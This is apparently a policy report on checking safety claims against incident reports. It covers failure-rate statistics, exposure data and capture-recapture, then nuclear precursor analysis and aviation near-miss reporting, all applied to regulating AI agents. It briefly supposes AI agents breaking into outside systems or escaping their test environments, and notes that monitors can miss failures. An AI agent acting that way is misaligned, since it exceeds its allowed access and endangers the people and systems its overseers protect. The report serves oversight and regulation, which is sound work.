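A high count is also more likely to arise by chance when regulators check many developers. If 20 developers made the same claim and each had a failure rate exactly at the limit, there would be about a one-half probability that at least one of them had seven or more failures. Seven reports are therefore better evidence against a developer that regulators already suspected than against one they singled out because it had the most reports.

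### Counts without exposure

All of these calculations require knowing that there were 300,000 runs. Eight failures in 80,000 runs would be a rate of ten per 100,000, while eight in 80 million would be a rate a thousand times lower. California's law does not require incident reports to include the number of runs, so state officials may have to rely on whatever usage figures the developer publishes.

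Without exposure data, people can mistake growth in a system's use for growth in its danger. Mengesha and colleagues estimated that American users sought support from chatbots about suicidal thoughts or self-harm in about 4 million conversations in 2024 and 12 million in 2025. They estimated that the chatbot encouraged the user or failed to discourage them in about 2.4 million of these conversations in 2024 and 4 million in 2025. The number of harmful responses therefore rose, but their share of the conversations fell from about 60% to about a third. Over the same period, matching entries in the AI Incident Database rose from two to 12. Someone who looked only at the database would probably have concluded that chatbots were becoming more dangerous to each user.

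These estimates are rough. The study calculated a probability of about 59% that use had grown while the rate of harm fell, and about 10% that the rate had risen. It also relied heavily on figures that OpenAI published about its own users and models, which it extended to other companies. That may be reasonable for studying a trend, but using the result to check OpenAI's safety claims would be circular.

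A developer can also choose an exposure figure that makes its system look safer. Suppose the failure is breaking into an outside system, and only 30,000 of the 300,000 runs gave agents access to a network. The other 270,000 runs could not have failed in this way. If there were no failures, the upper bound is ten per 100,000 for the relevant runs, compared with one per 100,000 for all runs. A claimed rate per run means little unless the developer explains which runs it counted.

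### Why reports increase

Reports may increase because detection has improved. Suppose the invented developer's agents have eight serious failures in each of two successive years, with 300,000 runs a year. In the first year, the developer's monitoring catches a quarter of the failures, and it files two reports. In the second, improved monitoring catches three-quarters, and it files six. The number of reports has tripled although the agents are no less safe. Eight failures in a year would refute the claim, but neither reported total does.

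*Underwriting the Agent Economy* (2026), a paper on insurance for AI agents, notes that the figures OpenAI and Anthropic disclose depend on how much each company invests in detection, and that their criteria for detecting and reporting incidents may change over time. News-based databases have a different bias, because journalists report more incidents when the public is more interested in AI and may stop covering individual incidents as AI becomes routine. According to the paper, incidents are probably heavily under-reported overall.

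Comparisons between companies have the same weakness. *The Agent Incident Registry* (2026), a catalogue of publicly disclosed failures by AI agents, warns that its counts reflect who publishes. Developers with mature disclosure programmes are more visible in it, and one independent research site supplies more entries than any other source. People seldom report controls that worked. The paper therefore says that none of its counts estimates how often failures happen or how risky a particular company is. If regulators or customers assumed that the company with the most recorded incidents was the least safe, companies would have a reason to look less hard for failures.

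Incident counts based on media coverage can track mandatory reports poorly. *AI Incident Monitoring through a Public Health Lens* compared self-driving car incidents in the media-based AI Incident Database with the crash reports that California requires from companies testing such cars. The database recorded at most four incidents a month, and none in 54% of the months compared, while the mandatory reports reached as many as 22 a month. The correlation between the two was only 0.123, where 1 would mean that they rose and fell together perfectly. Allowing for delays in media coverage did not improve the correlation much.

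Reporting delays also make a new system harder to judge. Self-driving incidents took an average of 170 days to appear in the database. If a developer cites six months without a listed incident, there may have been incidents that nobody has added yet.

### Estimating the missing incidents

Ecologists estimate the size of an animal population by marking the animals in one catch and checking what share of the next catch is marked. The same method, capture-recapture, can estimate how many incidents are missing from a register. Suppose developers have reported 40 incidents and members of the public have reported 20, with 10 incidents on both lists. The developers' list contains half of the public's incidents. If it also contains half of all incidents, there were about 80 in total, or 40 × 20 / 10. The two lists together cover 50 different incidents, so about 30 are on neither.

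This estimate provides the share of failures reported, which was missing from the earlier calculation. If developers report about half of their failures and the hypothetical developer is typical, an empty register puts the upper bound on its failure rate at two per 100,000 runs.

However, the method assumes that the two lists are independent, so that an incident on one list is no more or less likely than any other to be on the second. Public databases of AI incidents are not independent in this way. As Mengesha and colleagues explain, the AI Incident Database and the OECD's monitor both collect news reports, so a famous incident will probably appear in both and an obscure one in neither. This overlap makes the lists look more complete than they are. In the example, if 16 incidents were on both lists, the estimated total would be 50, even if there had really been 80.

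The estimate can also be too high. If victims mostly report incidents that developers have kept quiet about, the overlap might be only four, and the estimate would rise to 200. Comparing lists also can't count types of incidents that nobody detects, because they cannot appear on either list.

Somebody also has to match the incidents one by one. California's Office of Emergency Services could try this, because it receives reports from both developers and the public. Outsiders could not do it with anonymised annual totals.

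### Very low failure rates

The lower the claimed rate, the more exposure is needed to test it. In 2013, American drivers were involved in 1.09 deaths per 100 million miles. *Driving to Safety* (Kalra and Paddock, 2016) calculated that self-driving cars would have to travel 275 million miles without a death to show with 95% confidence that their fatality rate is no higher than this, which is the figure the rule of three gives. A fleet of 100 cars driving day and night at an average of 25 miles per hour would take about 12.5 years to cover that distance.

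That is the best case, because it assumes that nobody dies. If the cars had fatal crashes at about the human rate, estimating their rate to within 20% would take about 8.8 billion miles, or 400 years for the same fleet. If the cars were really 20% safer than human drivers, the company would need about 11 billion miles to have an 80% chance of demonstrating it.

Google's self-driving cars had covered about 1.3 million miles by 2015 without a death, but this record was almost worthless as evidence about fatal crashes. By the rule of three, it excluded only fatality rates above about 230 per 100 million miles, more than 200 times the human rate.

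Claims about common events are much easier to test. Kalra and Paddock calculated that 1.6 million miles without a crash would be enough to show that self-driving cars crash no more often than the reported rate for human drivers. This is a good reason to record near misses and minor failures, though a low rate of minor failures does not by itself prove a low rate of disasters. The benchmark also has to be accurate. Kalra and Paddock cite an estimate that corrects for under-reporting and raises the human crash rate from 190 to 382 per 100 million miles. A company that compared a complete count of its crashes with the reported human rate would make its cars look worse than they are.

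Derek Jones, who writes about software engineering, objected that Kalra and Paddock's fleet of 100 cars was arbitrary. He pointed out that 100,000 cars driven for an hour a day, 250 days a year, would cover 8.8 billion miles in 14 years. Strigini (2025), in *Autonomous Vehicle Safety*, replied that Kalra and Paddock were asking what a company can show before it is allowed to put large numbers of cars on the road. Collecting the evidence with 100,000 cars would expose the public to the risk before the evidence was available.

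AI agents can accumulate runs faster than test cars accumulate miles, so some claims may be testable before release. The hypothetical developer needs 300,000 runs without a failure to support its claim of one failure per 100,000 runs, but it would need 300 million to support a claim of one per 100 million.

Strigini had made a more general version of the argument decades earlier, with Littlewood, in *Validation of Ultra-High Dependability for Software-based Systems* (1993). They considered requirements such as fewer than one catastrophic failure per billion hours in aircraft systems. They used Bayesian statistics, which updates an observer's prior beliefs as evidence arrives. They showed that, for an observer who begins with no information about the failure rate, a system that has worked for a certain time has only an even chance of working for the same time again. After 300,000 runs without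 a failure, there is a 50% chance of a failure in the next 300,000. To expect even odds of a billion more hours without a failure, the observer would first have to see a billion hours without one, which would take a single machine about 114,000 years.

Someone with good prior reasons to trust the system can reach a stronger conclusion, but that conclusion rests mostly on those reasons. Littlewood and Strigini give the example of an engineer who wants even odds that a system will run for a million hours, but can test it for only a thousand. The engineer would essentially have to believe in those odds before starting the test.

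Finding and fixing faults helps less and less as a system improves, because the most frequent faults tend to appear first. In tests of one command-and-control system, total running time increased nearly 12-fold, but the average time between failures increased less than fourfold. A fix can also introduce a new fault, and Littlewood and Strigini argue that running the system for a long time again seems to be the only way to be confident that it hasn't.

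### Why a new model starts almost afresh

All these calculations assume that the system and its use stay the same. AI developers often replace their models and give them new tools and tasks, so the invented developer's 300,000 clean runs may be weak evidence about its next model. Strigini compares the problem to certifying an airliner. Regulators know that most types of large airliner have had low accident rates, but before a new type carries any passengers, they have to decide whether it will be one of the rare exceptions.

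A developer might reply that all of its earlier models were safe. Littlewood and Strigini give a simple formula for how much such a record supports a claim about the next product. If all n previous products succeeded and the observer has no other information, the probability that the next will succeed is (n + 1)/(n + 2). If four earlier models all met the claimed failure rate, the fifth has a five in six chance of meeting it. The one in six chance that it will not is large if the failures are serious. Littlewood and Strigini think even this calculation is probably optimistic, because it treats the products as similar, and nobody has a convincing way to measure how similar two pieces of software are. The National Academies likewise warn that an organisation with the best process can still produce seriously flawed software.

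Developers with bad records can use the same argument. Eight failures by last year's model refute the safety claim about that model, but the developer can say that the new one is different. To use the old reports against the new claim, a critic would have to show that the cause of the failures is still present, for instance because both models run in the same badly configured test environment.

Littlewood and Strigini (2011) reconsidered the argument after 20 years in *Validation of ultra-high dependability…* and thought its basic message still held. They denied having set a fixed numerical limit on what testing can establish, because the limit depends on the system and the available evidence. Faster computers had allowed much more simulated testing, but doubts about the test itself then became more important, such as whether it could correctly tell a failure from a success. If an AI developer's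 monitor cannot recognise a certain kind of failure, simulating 300 million runs instead of 300,000 will not reveal it.

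## Nuclear power: calculated accident risk compared with reported events

Engineers calculate the probability of a nuclear meltdown because there have been too few meltdowns to measure it by counting them. The result is a claim about future risk, which is the hardest kind of claim to test. In the United States, reports of much smaller events have provided a partial check. Analysts estimate how close each event came to damaging a reactor's core, add up the estimates and compare the total with the calculated risk.

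### What reactor operators must report

The Nuclear Regulatory Commission (NRC) licenses American power reactors and requires their operators to notify it of certain events, usually by telephone. eCFR's *Immediate notification requirements for operating nuclear power reactors*, from the online edition of the federal regulations, sets the deadlines:

- one hour after declaring an emergency, or after departing from the plant's operating limits to deal with one;
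- four hours after an unplanned emergency shutdown, an injection of emergency cooling water into the reactor, or a safety or environmental event that will lead to a news release;
- eight hours after serious degradation of a safety barrier, the unplanned start of an emergency system such as a backup generator, or a fault that could have stopped the plant from shutting down, removing heat or containing radioactive material.

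Operators must report most of these events even if nobody was hurt and no radiation escaped, so the duty covers much less serious events than California's AI law does. The NRC typically posts each notification on its website by the next business day, according to *Proposed Rule* (2024), a paper by NRC staff.

For most of these events the operator must also send a written "licensee event report" within 60 days of discovery. These reports are also public, and they must contain much more information than California requires from AI developers. eCFR's *Licensee event report system* requires enough detail for an engineer who does not know the plant to understand the complete event. The report must state which equipment was already out of service, how staff discovered each failure, what caused it, and what other equipment could have done the same job. It must also mention similar earlier events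 at the plant, and the NRC can demand more information if the event was complex.

The rules exclude some failures. If one pump breaks while an identical pump is available, the operator does not have to report a loss of the safety function. But it must report a single cause that disables both pumps, because a backup gives little protection if the same fault can disable it.

The NRC has been reducing these reporting duties for years. Its *Reporting requirements for nuclear power reactors and independent spent fuel storage installations* (2000) reduced reporting of events with little or no safety significance. In 2018 the Nuclear Energy Institute, the industry's trade association, asked the agency to end immediate notification requirements for all non-emergency events. The staff's 2024 paper proposed dropping six categories, for a net saving of $3.7 million to $4.7 million over the life of the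 rule.

Operators would still have to send written reports about three of the six: injections of emergency cooling water, starts of safety systems, and faults that could have disabled a safety function. The written-report rule has no matching category for the other three: events that prompt a news release, the transport of a contaminated person to hospital, and a major loss of emergency communications. The NRC staff acknowledged that headquarters and the public would learn of some events later. One staff member formally objected that the change conflicted with the agency's principle of openness.

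By February 2026 the agency had merged the proposal into a broader overhaul under a presidential executive order, according to the NRC's *Rulemaking Activities Planned* (2026). gHale's *Nuclear Reactor Regulation Overhaul Proposed* (2026) reports that the overhaul would "update" the reporting of non-emergency events and reduce routine reporting. PolicyRisk's *NRC Updates Nuclear Licenses with No Safety Risks* gives 9 November as the deadline for public comments. If the final rule follows the 2024 draft, outsiders may wait two months for news they now get in a day. Precursor analysis would be less affected because it relies mainly on the written reports.

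### From an event to a probability

In precursor analysis, an analyst takes a reported event and works out what else would have had to fail before the core was damaged. This requires an accident model, which begins with a disturbance, such as a storm that cuts the plant off from the electricity grid, and branches each time a safety system either works or fails. Some branches end with a safely cooled reactor and others with a damaged core. Multiplying the probabilities along a branch gives the probability of reaching its end.

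Suppose a plant has two emergency generators and a steam-driven pump, any one of which can keep the core cool after the grid fails. Each fails one time in 20, independently of the others. The core overheats only if all three fail, which has a probability of 1/20 × 1/20 × 1/20, or one in 8,000.

Now suppose the plant reports that a storm cut its grid connection while one generator was under repair. The second generator started and the core stayed cool. The analyst sets the first generator's probability of failure to 1 but leaves the others at one in 20, including the second, which worked but might not have. The event therefore had a one in 400 probability of damaging the core.

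A fault can be a precursor even if no storm comes. If the first generator was out of order for 30 days, and the grid fails about once in 25 years, the probability of a grid failure during those days was about 0.0033. Multiplying this by one in 400 gives a risk of about eight in a million, nearly all of it due to the fault. The NRC's usual threshold for a precursor is one in a million, and its threshold for a "significant" precursor is one in 1,000.

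To estimate an accident rate, analysts add up the probabilities for all the precursors and divide by the operating time. Suppose a group of reactors operates for 400 reactor-years (one reactor-year is one reactor running for a year) and has three precursors, with probabilities of 0.0025, 0.01 and 0.1. The total is 0.1125, so the estimated rate is about one damaged core per 3,600 reactor-years. That estimate would cast doubt on an operator's claim of one per 20,000. However, a single event supplies almost nine-tenths of the total, so a mistake about that event would change the estimate a great deal.

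The method provides much more information from the same operating history than a count of accidents does. By the rule of three, 400 reactor-years without a damaged core would exclude only rates above about one per 130 reactor-years. But the estimate is not fully independent of the claim it tests, because operators' reports show only how often disturbances happen and which equipment failed. The remaining probabilities come from a model much like the one used in the original calculation. If both models omit a way for the two generators to fail together, both will understate the risk.

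### The test of the Reactor Safety Study

In 1975 a team led by Norman Rasmussen, a nuclear engineer at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology, completed the Reactor Safety Study for the Nuclear Regulatory Commission (NRC). The team analysed two reactors in detail and estimated the probability of a core melt at about one in 20,000 per reactor per year. In 1978 a review group led by the physicist Harold Lewis concluded that the team had understated the uncertainty in its results, and recommended that the NRC analyse accident precursors as they occurred. The NRC withdrew its endorsement of the study's executive summary in January 1979.

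In September 1977 a relief valve stuck open at the Davis-Besse plant in Ohio, and misleading instruments led the operators to cut off emergency cooling water. The reactor was running at low power, and they closed off the valve after about 20 minutes. In March 1979 the same thing happened at Three Mile Island in Pennsylvania, which had a reactor from the same manufacturer. That reactor was near full power, the operators took more than two hours to close off the valve, and about half the core melted. The company that ran Davis-Besse had reported the earlier event, but nobody had made sure that the operators at Three Mile Island learned from it.

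In *Precursors to Potential Severe Core Damage Accidents* (1982), a study for the NRC, J. W. Minarick and C. A. Kukielka carried out the comparison that Lewis's group had made possible. They screened about 19,400 event reports from 1969 to 1979 and identified 169 precursors. From these they estimated 1.7 to 4.5 cases of severe core damage per 1,000 reactor-years, roughly 34 to 90 times the Reactor Safety Study's equivalent figure of 0.05.

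Most of the estimated risk came from Three Mile Island and two other events. A 1975 fire at Browns Ferry in Alabama began when a worker used a candle to look for air leaks. In a 1978 failure at Rancho Seco in California, a dropped light bulb knocked out many of the control room's instruments.

The Institute of Nuclear Power Operations (INPO), which the industry had founded after Three Mile Island, replied that the estimate was far too high because the analysts' general models missed differences between plants and underestimated operators' ability to recover from equipment failures. The industry could also point out that plants had made many changes since the accident, so a rate from the 1970s overstated the current danger.

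These objections are partly valid. A pump that staff can restart by hand is less dangerous than one that stays broken, and the estimate describes the reactors of the 1970s, not those of 1982. But the Reactor Safety Study's claim was also about those earlier reactors. Even if Minarick and Kukielka's lower figure were ten times too high, the corrected figure would still be more than three times the study's.

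The accident itself was also evidence that the study's figure was too low. American power reactors had operated for about 430 reactor-years by the end of 1979. If the study's figure was right, the probability of at least one core melt in that time was about 2%. One melt in 430 reactor-years is a rate of about 2.3 per 1,000 reactor-years, which is within Minarick and Kukielka's range. The comparison isn't exact, because severe core damage does not always mean a melted core, but this difference seems too small to explain the gap between their estimate and the study's. The precursors were evidence that the accident was not a one-off, because other plants had come close to severe core damage in different ways.

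The NRC has continued the work as its Accident Sequence Precursor programme. Through 2023 it had identified no significant precursor after 2002. The closest event was in August 2020, when a windstorm cut the Duane Arnold plant in Iowa off from the grid and the calculated probability of core damage was about eight in 10,000. This record is better evidence of improvement than a similar fall in AI incident reports would be, because the NRC knows how long every reactor has run and staff can hardly overlook an emergency shutdown or a power cut. Staff can much more easily miss slow damage that nobody has looked for.

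### Davis-Besse and the duty to tell the truth

The last significant precursor was in 2002, again at Davis-Besse. In early 2001 the Oconee plant in South Carolina had reported cracks in the metal tubes through which control rods enter the reactor. That August the NRC asked the operators of similar plants how they had inspected their reactor heads, the heavy steel lids that these tubes pass through. It wanted the plants at greatest risk to inspect theirs by the end of the year.

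FirstEnergy Nuclear Operating Company, which ran Davis-Besse, wanted to keep the plant running until its next refuelling stop, in spring 2002. The company cited inspections of the reactor vessel head in 1996, 1998 and 2000 as evidence that this was safe. It did not make clear that crusts of boric acid, which leaking coolant leaves behind, had prevented its staff from seeing parts of the head. The NRC's staff had drafted an order to shut the plant down but accepted a compromise date in February.

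In March 2002 workers discovered that the acid had eaten a hole more than six inches deep in the head. Only a stainless steel lining less than half an inch thick was holding back the reactor's high-pressure coolant there. The NRC later calculated that the plant's condition had created about a six in 1,000 chance of core damage.

Federal rules require operators to give the NRC information that is complete and accurate in all material respects. In 2005 the agency proposed a fine of $5.45 million, its largest ever, mostly for operating the reactor with the leak and partly for giving the NRC inaccurate and incomplete information. In 2006 the company agreed to pay $28 million to avoid prosecution, and accepted that the government could prove that company employees had knowingly misled the NRC. Juries later convicted two former employees and acquitted a contractor.

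Davis-Besse's own event reports could not have exposed the false statements, because the company's staff had not found the hole and so the company had not reported it. But the NRC learned from Oconee's reports what to ask the company, and investigators could then compare its specific, dated answers with Davis-Besse's inspection records. Similarly, if one AI developer reports that its agents escaped through a certain kind of network fault, a regulator can ask every other developer in writing whether it has checked for that fault.

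The duty, like the EU's penalties under the AI Act, covers only what a company tells the regulator. The regulator also has to follow up. An NRC task force concluded in 2002 that the agency had known of warning signs at Davis-Besse, such as filters that kept clogging with rust and boric acid, but had failed to recognise what they meant.

### INPO's confidential reports

The public reports contain only part of what the industry knows. The Institute of Nuclear Power Operations (INPO) sends teams of experienced staff to grade each plant and circulates analyses of mishaps among its members. It keeps both confidential so that people will speak frankly. Poor grades still have consequences, because chief executives see how their plants compare and the industry's insurer considers the grades when it sets premiums.

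INPO also gave the NRC copies of its reports on significant events, on condition that the agency did not release them. In 1984 the Critical Mass Energy Project, an anti-nuclear group founded by the consumer advocate Ralph Nader, requested them under the Freedom of Information Act. That law lets agencies withhold "confidential" commercial information, and the dispute was over what "confidential" meant. Since 1974, courts had treated such information as confidential if releasing it would make similar information harder for the government to obtain in future, or would substantially harm a company's competitive position.

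In *Critical Mass Energy Project v. NRC* (1992), the federal appeals court in Washington made it easier for the government to withhold information that companies provide voluntarily. The government may do so if the company would not customarily release the information to the public. INPO's reports met this test, so the NRC could keep them secret even though it had the power to demand the same information.

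The Supreme Court went further in *Food Marketing Institute v. Argus Leader Media* (2019), a case about how much individual shops earned from food stamps. It held that commercial information is confidential at least when its owner customarily and actually keeps it private and the government has given an assurance of privacy. A company no longer has to show that release would cause it substantial competitive harm, even if the law required it to submit the information. The Court did not decide whether the assurance is required.

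Congress had moved in the other direction in 2016, when it told agencies to withhold information only if they could foresee harm to an interest that the exemption protects. Courts have since disagreed about what counts as harm when the information is commercial. On balance, the law now favours secrecy more than it did when the group made its request. An AI developer that reported a near miss to a federal agency in return for a promise of privacy would probably have a strong case for keeping the report from journalists.

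INPO keeps its members' frank analysis of events secret, but a public check remains because operators' mandatory reports on the same events are public. Outsiders can therefore usually learn that an event happened, but they cannot fully check the failure rates behind the NRC's estimate of how serious it was. The NRC takes much of its data on how often pumps, valves and generators fail from an INPO database that outsiders cannot freely inspect.

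### What made the comparison possible

Testing the Reactor Safety Study required accident models as well as honest reports. Analysts could build a modest number of models and reuse them because American power reactors belong to two basic types, both cooled by ordinary water. INPO's complaint about general models shows that the reactors still differed in ways that affected the analysis.

Operating time was also easy to establish, because a running power reactor feeds electricity into the grid, so an operator could hardly claim an extra year of operation. Agent runs leave no comparable public trace.

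The accident model is probably the hardest part to reproduce for AI. Nuclear engineers agree that a damaged core is the outcome to avoid, and they agree on most of the ways it can happen. An analyst who reads that a generator failed during a storm can therefore place that event in the model. No comparable model exists for an AI agent that leaves its test environment. One expert might think that several unlikely steps still separated the escape from a catastrophe, while another might think that a catastrophe was avoided only because the agent did not pursue one. They would calculate very different probabilities from the same report.

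Ortega (2025), in *AI threats to national security can be countered through an incident regime*, suggests a substitute that draws partly on the NRC's rules. Before releasing a frontier system, a developer would write a structured argument that it poses no unacceptable threat to national security. The developer might claim, for example, that the system cannot help a technically skilled user without security expertise find and exploit software weaknesses. The developer would then have to report any event that weakened a claim within 24 hours of discovering it. This would settle in advance which events matter and tie each report to a particular claim. But without probabilities, nobody could add the events up and compare them with a claimed accident rate.

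*The Nuclear Analogy in AI Governance Research* (Hatz, 2025) reviews 43 works that draw lessons for AI from nuclear history. It argues that a successful nuclear policy can be instructive even if it would fail for AI, in reply to critics who object that AI is a general-purpose technology that is hard to detect and develops unpredictably. Hatz's argument seems right for precursor analysis. AI regulators could adopt the detailed written reports and the duty of accuracy now, but they would need an accident model and reliable exposure data before they could estimate accident rates.

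They could also adopt the NRC's practice of stationing inspectors at the sites it regulates. The Code of Federal Regulations (2014) requires operators to give resident inspectors immediate, unfettered access to the plant. The resident inspectors at Davis-Besse missed the hole for years. But the NRC had the authority to insist on an inspection of the reactor head, and that inspection resolved within days a question that months of letters from the company had left open.

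## Aviation: investigations and reports that were on file before the accident

American pilots, controllers and airlines report near misses through several separate systems, most of which are closed to the public. Warnings were on file before both the Boeing 737 MAX crash in Ethiopia in 2019 and the midair collision over Washington in 2025. Hardly anyone outside the industry understood them until people had died, and then mostly because investigators could demand the evidence.

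### The reporting systems and their readers

Airlines must immediately notify the National Transportation Safety Board (NTSB) of accidents and certain serious incidents. The NTSB is an independent federal agency that investigates accidents but does not regulate airlines. It publishes a final report and a docket that contains much of the evidence, such as interview transcripts and technical studies.

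Airlines must also report mechanical failures and defects to the FAA, and anyone can search these service difficulty reports online. Because the reports concern faulty equipment, they would not reveal that pilots had misunderstood a system that was working as its designers intended.

The main public source on human error is NASA's voluntary Aviation Safety Reporting System. A pilot who reports an unintentional violation within ten days can usually avoid a fine or suspension. A journalist who used the database told Texas Standard that NASA removes the pilot's name, the airline, the city and the exact date before publication. NASA also warns readers not to infer how common a problem is from the number of reports, because people choose whether to report.

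Airlines also run their own voluntary reporting programmes. NTSB's *Midair Collision over the Potomac River* (2026), the final report on the Washington accident, explains that federal rules shield accepted reports from public disclosure and that employers cannot use the reports to discipline staff. Airlines pool these reports with flight-recorder data in the FAA's Aviation Safety Information Analysis and Sharing (ASIAS) programme, which had more than 250 participants by 2024. Under a 2012 agreement, the NTSB may request ASIAS data only about specific airline accidents, and it needs the programme board's approval both to receive the data and to publish them.

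The European Union's Regulation 376/2014 requires pilots, controllers, engineers and others to report specified events within 72 hours. Regulators and accident investigators can read the reports in a central database, while manufacturers, airlines and researchers can request information relevant to their work. The public receives annual safety reviews but cannot look up an individual airline's reports.

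### The Boeing 737 MAX

On 29 October 2018 a Lion Air 737 MAX crashed off Indonesia, killing 189 people. A faulty sensor had caused an automatic system called MCAS to push the plane's nose down repeatedly. Boeing had not mentioned MCAS in the pilots' manual. A month after the crash it assured passengers that the MAX was "as safe as any airplane that has ever flown the skies".

In February 2019 the FAA's head of aviation safety, Ali Bahrami, told two members of Congress that the first MAX crash was a "one off" and attributed it to poor pilot performance, according to the *Final Committee Report* issued in 2020 by the Democratic majority of the House Transportation and Infrastructure Committee. On 10 March 2019, MCAS again pushed a MAX's nose down, and the plane crashed in Ethiopia, killing 157 people.

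According to Good Morning America, the FAA estimated in December 2018 that if MCAS were left unchanged, the fleet might have more than 15 fatal crashes over its life of about 45 years, an average of one every three years. House Democrats released the estimate in December 2019, nine months after the second crash.

The FAA expected 15 crashes without a software change, so it had little basis for describing the first as a one-off. But the estimate did not prove that the FAA was wrong to let the planes fly while Boeing worked on the change. The FAA had told airlines how pilots should respond if the nose dropped. Few of the planned aircraft were in service yet, so the risk over a few months was much lower than the lifetime figure.

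Two days after the second crash, the Dallas Morning News reported finding at least five complaints about the MAX in NASA's database. Pilots had filed them soon after the first crash, according to KLCC's *Pilots Voiced Concerns To Federal Database About Boeing 737 Max 8 Jets* (2019). One captain called the flight manual "inadequate and almost criminally insufficient" (The Philadelphia Inquirer, 2019).

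The complaints were weaker evidence than they first seemed. The Fort Worth Star-Telegram searched the same database and found only three complaints. Scripps News reported that most of the complaints did not specify which MAX model was involved. Some pilots described the nose dropping just after switching on the autopilot, but MCAS operates only when the autopilot is off, so they had probably experienced a different problem. The captain's complaint about the manual was more useful because it identified a real omission that anyone with a copy could have confirmed.

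American and Southwest said they had received no reports of problems with MCAS. Outsiders could not check this against the complaints in NASA's database, because NASA had removed the airlines' names. Even if these airlines' pilots had written some of the complaints, both statements could have been true, because a pilot can report to NASA without telling the airline. Leaders of United's pilots' union said that the airline had tracked 23,000 hours of MAX flights without finding a problem. By the rule of three, that record ruled out only rates above about one problem per 7,700 hours, so it provided almost no information about the risk of a fatal fault.

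The FAA grounded the MAX on 13 March 2019. It cited evidence from the crash site and satellite tracking data, and did not mention the pilots' complaints.

The strongest evidence against Boeing's assurances was in the company's own files. House investigators interviewed two dozen Boeing and FAA employees and collected about 600,000 pages of records, according to the Arkansas Democrat-Gazette. The House Transportation and Infrastructure Committee found that in a 2012 simulator test, a Boeing pilot took more than ten seconds to respond when MCAS activated, and described the result as "catastrophic". Boeing did not give the FAA this result and continued to assume that airline pilots would recognise the problem and respond quickly.

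The committee also found that a cockpit alert meant to warn pilots when the plane's two angle sensors disagreed did not work on most MAX aircraft. Boeing employees at several levels knew this, but the company did not tell airlines, pilots or the FAA, and kept delivering planes with the fault. Boeing and the FAA did not consider the alert critical to safety. The committee accepted that the omission might not have directly endangered any aircraft, but thought a working alert could have warned Lion Air's crew and mechanics about the faulty sensor.

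The day before the Lion Air crash, MCAS malfunctioned on the same aircraft, but that crew regained control and landed safely. Their entry in the maintenance log omitted the continuous stall warning and the emergency procedure they had used, so the mechanics and the next crew did not know how serious the problem had been. Indonesia's investigators described this in their final report in October 2019. Even a complete register of incidents would have been of little use if its entry for that flight had been copied from the log.

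In 2022 the Securities and Exchange Commission, which polices what companies tell investors, charged Boeing with making misleading statements about the MAX. When Boeing called the plane as safe as any other, an internal review had already concluded that MCAS posed a safety issue, and the company had begun to redesign it. No reporting system would have made that review public. Boeing paid $200 million to settle the case without admitting or denying the charges.

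### The Washington collision

On 29 January 2025, an Army Black Hawk helicopter collided with a regional jet approaching Reagan National Airport in Washington, killing all 67 people aboard both aircraft. The helicopter was following Route 4, a charted path along the Potomac River that crossed the approach to runway 33. The NTSB calculated that a helicopter flying over the east bank at the route's 200-foot limit would pass only about 75 feet below a landing plane, and even closer if it flew farther from the bank.

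Two months earlier, the FAA had rejected an NTSB recommendation that it require more aircraft to carry receivers that show where nearby aircraft are. *On The NTSB Final Report on the DCA Midair Collision* (Homendy, 2026), the NTSB chairwoman's testimony to Congress, quotes the FAA's response that the existing requirements "continue to adequately address the needs of aviation safety". NTSB simulations later showed that such a receiver could have alerted the jet's crew 59 seconds before the collision. The warning they actually received came about 20 seconds before it and did not tell them where to look.

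After the accident, investigators searched every system that might have contained a warning. The table shows what they found about encounters near the airport.

| Source | Period | What it contained | Who could read it before the accident |
|---|---|---|---|
| NASA's database | 1988–2024 | 33 reports of close calls between airplanes and helicopters | Anyone |
| FAA's near midair collision database | 1987–March 2021 | 30 reports involving aircraft of any kind | Anyone, though the FAA stopped updating it in 2021 |
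| Airline pilots' voluntary reports | February 2020–October 2024 | 85 reports of close calls with helicopters | Airlines (their own reports) and ASIAS |
| Controllers' voluntary reports | January 2011–August 2023 | 26 reports of close calls between airplanes and helicopters | The FAA and ASIAS |
| Controllers' mandatory reports | March 2013–March 2024 | 90 reports of close calls between airplanes and helicopters | The FAA and ASIAS |
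| Radar data on commercial flights | October 2021–December 2024 | 15,214 encounters with helicopters within one nautical mile sideways and 400 feet vertically, of which 85 were within 1,500 feet sideways and 200 feet vertically | The FAA and ASIAS |
| Radar data on helicopter Routes 1 and 4 | January 2018–February 2025 | 348 encounters with airplanes within 500 feet | The FAA |

The 85 pilot reports and the 85 closest radar encounters are different sets of events, and the matching numbers are a coincidence.

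Investigators also knew that there were 944,179 commercial take-offs and landings in the period covered by the larger radar count. About one in 60 involved an encounter within the wider limits, and about one in 11,000 involved an encounter within the narrower ones. Many of the 15,214 encounters may have been routine, because the radar data do not show whether the pilots could see each other and had agreed to keep apart.

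An outsider counting the reports in NASA's database would have found fewer than one a year. Radar recorded an average of 5.6 encounters a month within 500 feet on just two helicopter routes, or about 67 a year. Airline pilots filed about 18 voluntary reports a year. Even if each had described a different one of those encounters, the reports would have covered only about a quarter of them. NASA's warning against inferring rates from its database was justified here.

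The pilots' and controllers' descriptions were more informative than the count. One pilot approaching runway 33 had to change course about 400 feet above the ground to avoid a helicopter. A tower supervisor reported a helicopter at 800 feet where the limit was 200 feet. In April 2024 a pilot passed about 300 feet above a helicopter that controllers had not mentioned, and asked for better separation from helicopter traffic. These reports could have refuted a claim that helicopters always kept to their altitude limits. A careful reader could also have learned from them how a collision might happen, but not how likely one was.

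A standard safety indicator would have misled that reader. It measures how often equipment on airliners issues commands to climb or descend to avoid a collision. From February 2020 to February 2025, such commands occurred on 13.9 of every 10,000 flights near the airport, compared with a national average of 21.7. The airport ranked 114th of the 257 that the FAA tracked. But the equipment does not issue these commands to a descending plane below 900 feet, where false alarms would be frequent, so the indicator could not measure the danger close to the runway.

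### Why nobody acted on the warnings

The FAA's automated system for finding dangerous encounters flagged 874 near Washington between June 2022 and May 2025. Homendy testified that the FAA's reviewers classified none of them as near midair collisions, although pilots and controllers reported several close calls in that time. The reviewers focused on whether anyone had broken a rule, which was a poor way to measure risk because two aircraft could pass dangerously close while both pilots followed the rules. The reviewers also did not normally look for voluntary reports about the same encounter, and the FAA had no standard definition of "too close".

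Other organisations had even less information. The Army did not take part in the data-sharing programme or monitor how its helicopters flew, and its own near-miss reporting system contained no incidents near the airport. The NTSB reports that in one analysis of the northern part of Route 4, where the collision happened, 260 of the 523 helicopter flights exceeded the altitude limit at some point. The airline received data on collision warnings but had no access to the radar data. Helicopter operators often did not know that they had set off an airliner's collision warning. One operator changed its procedures after learning that it had.

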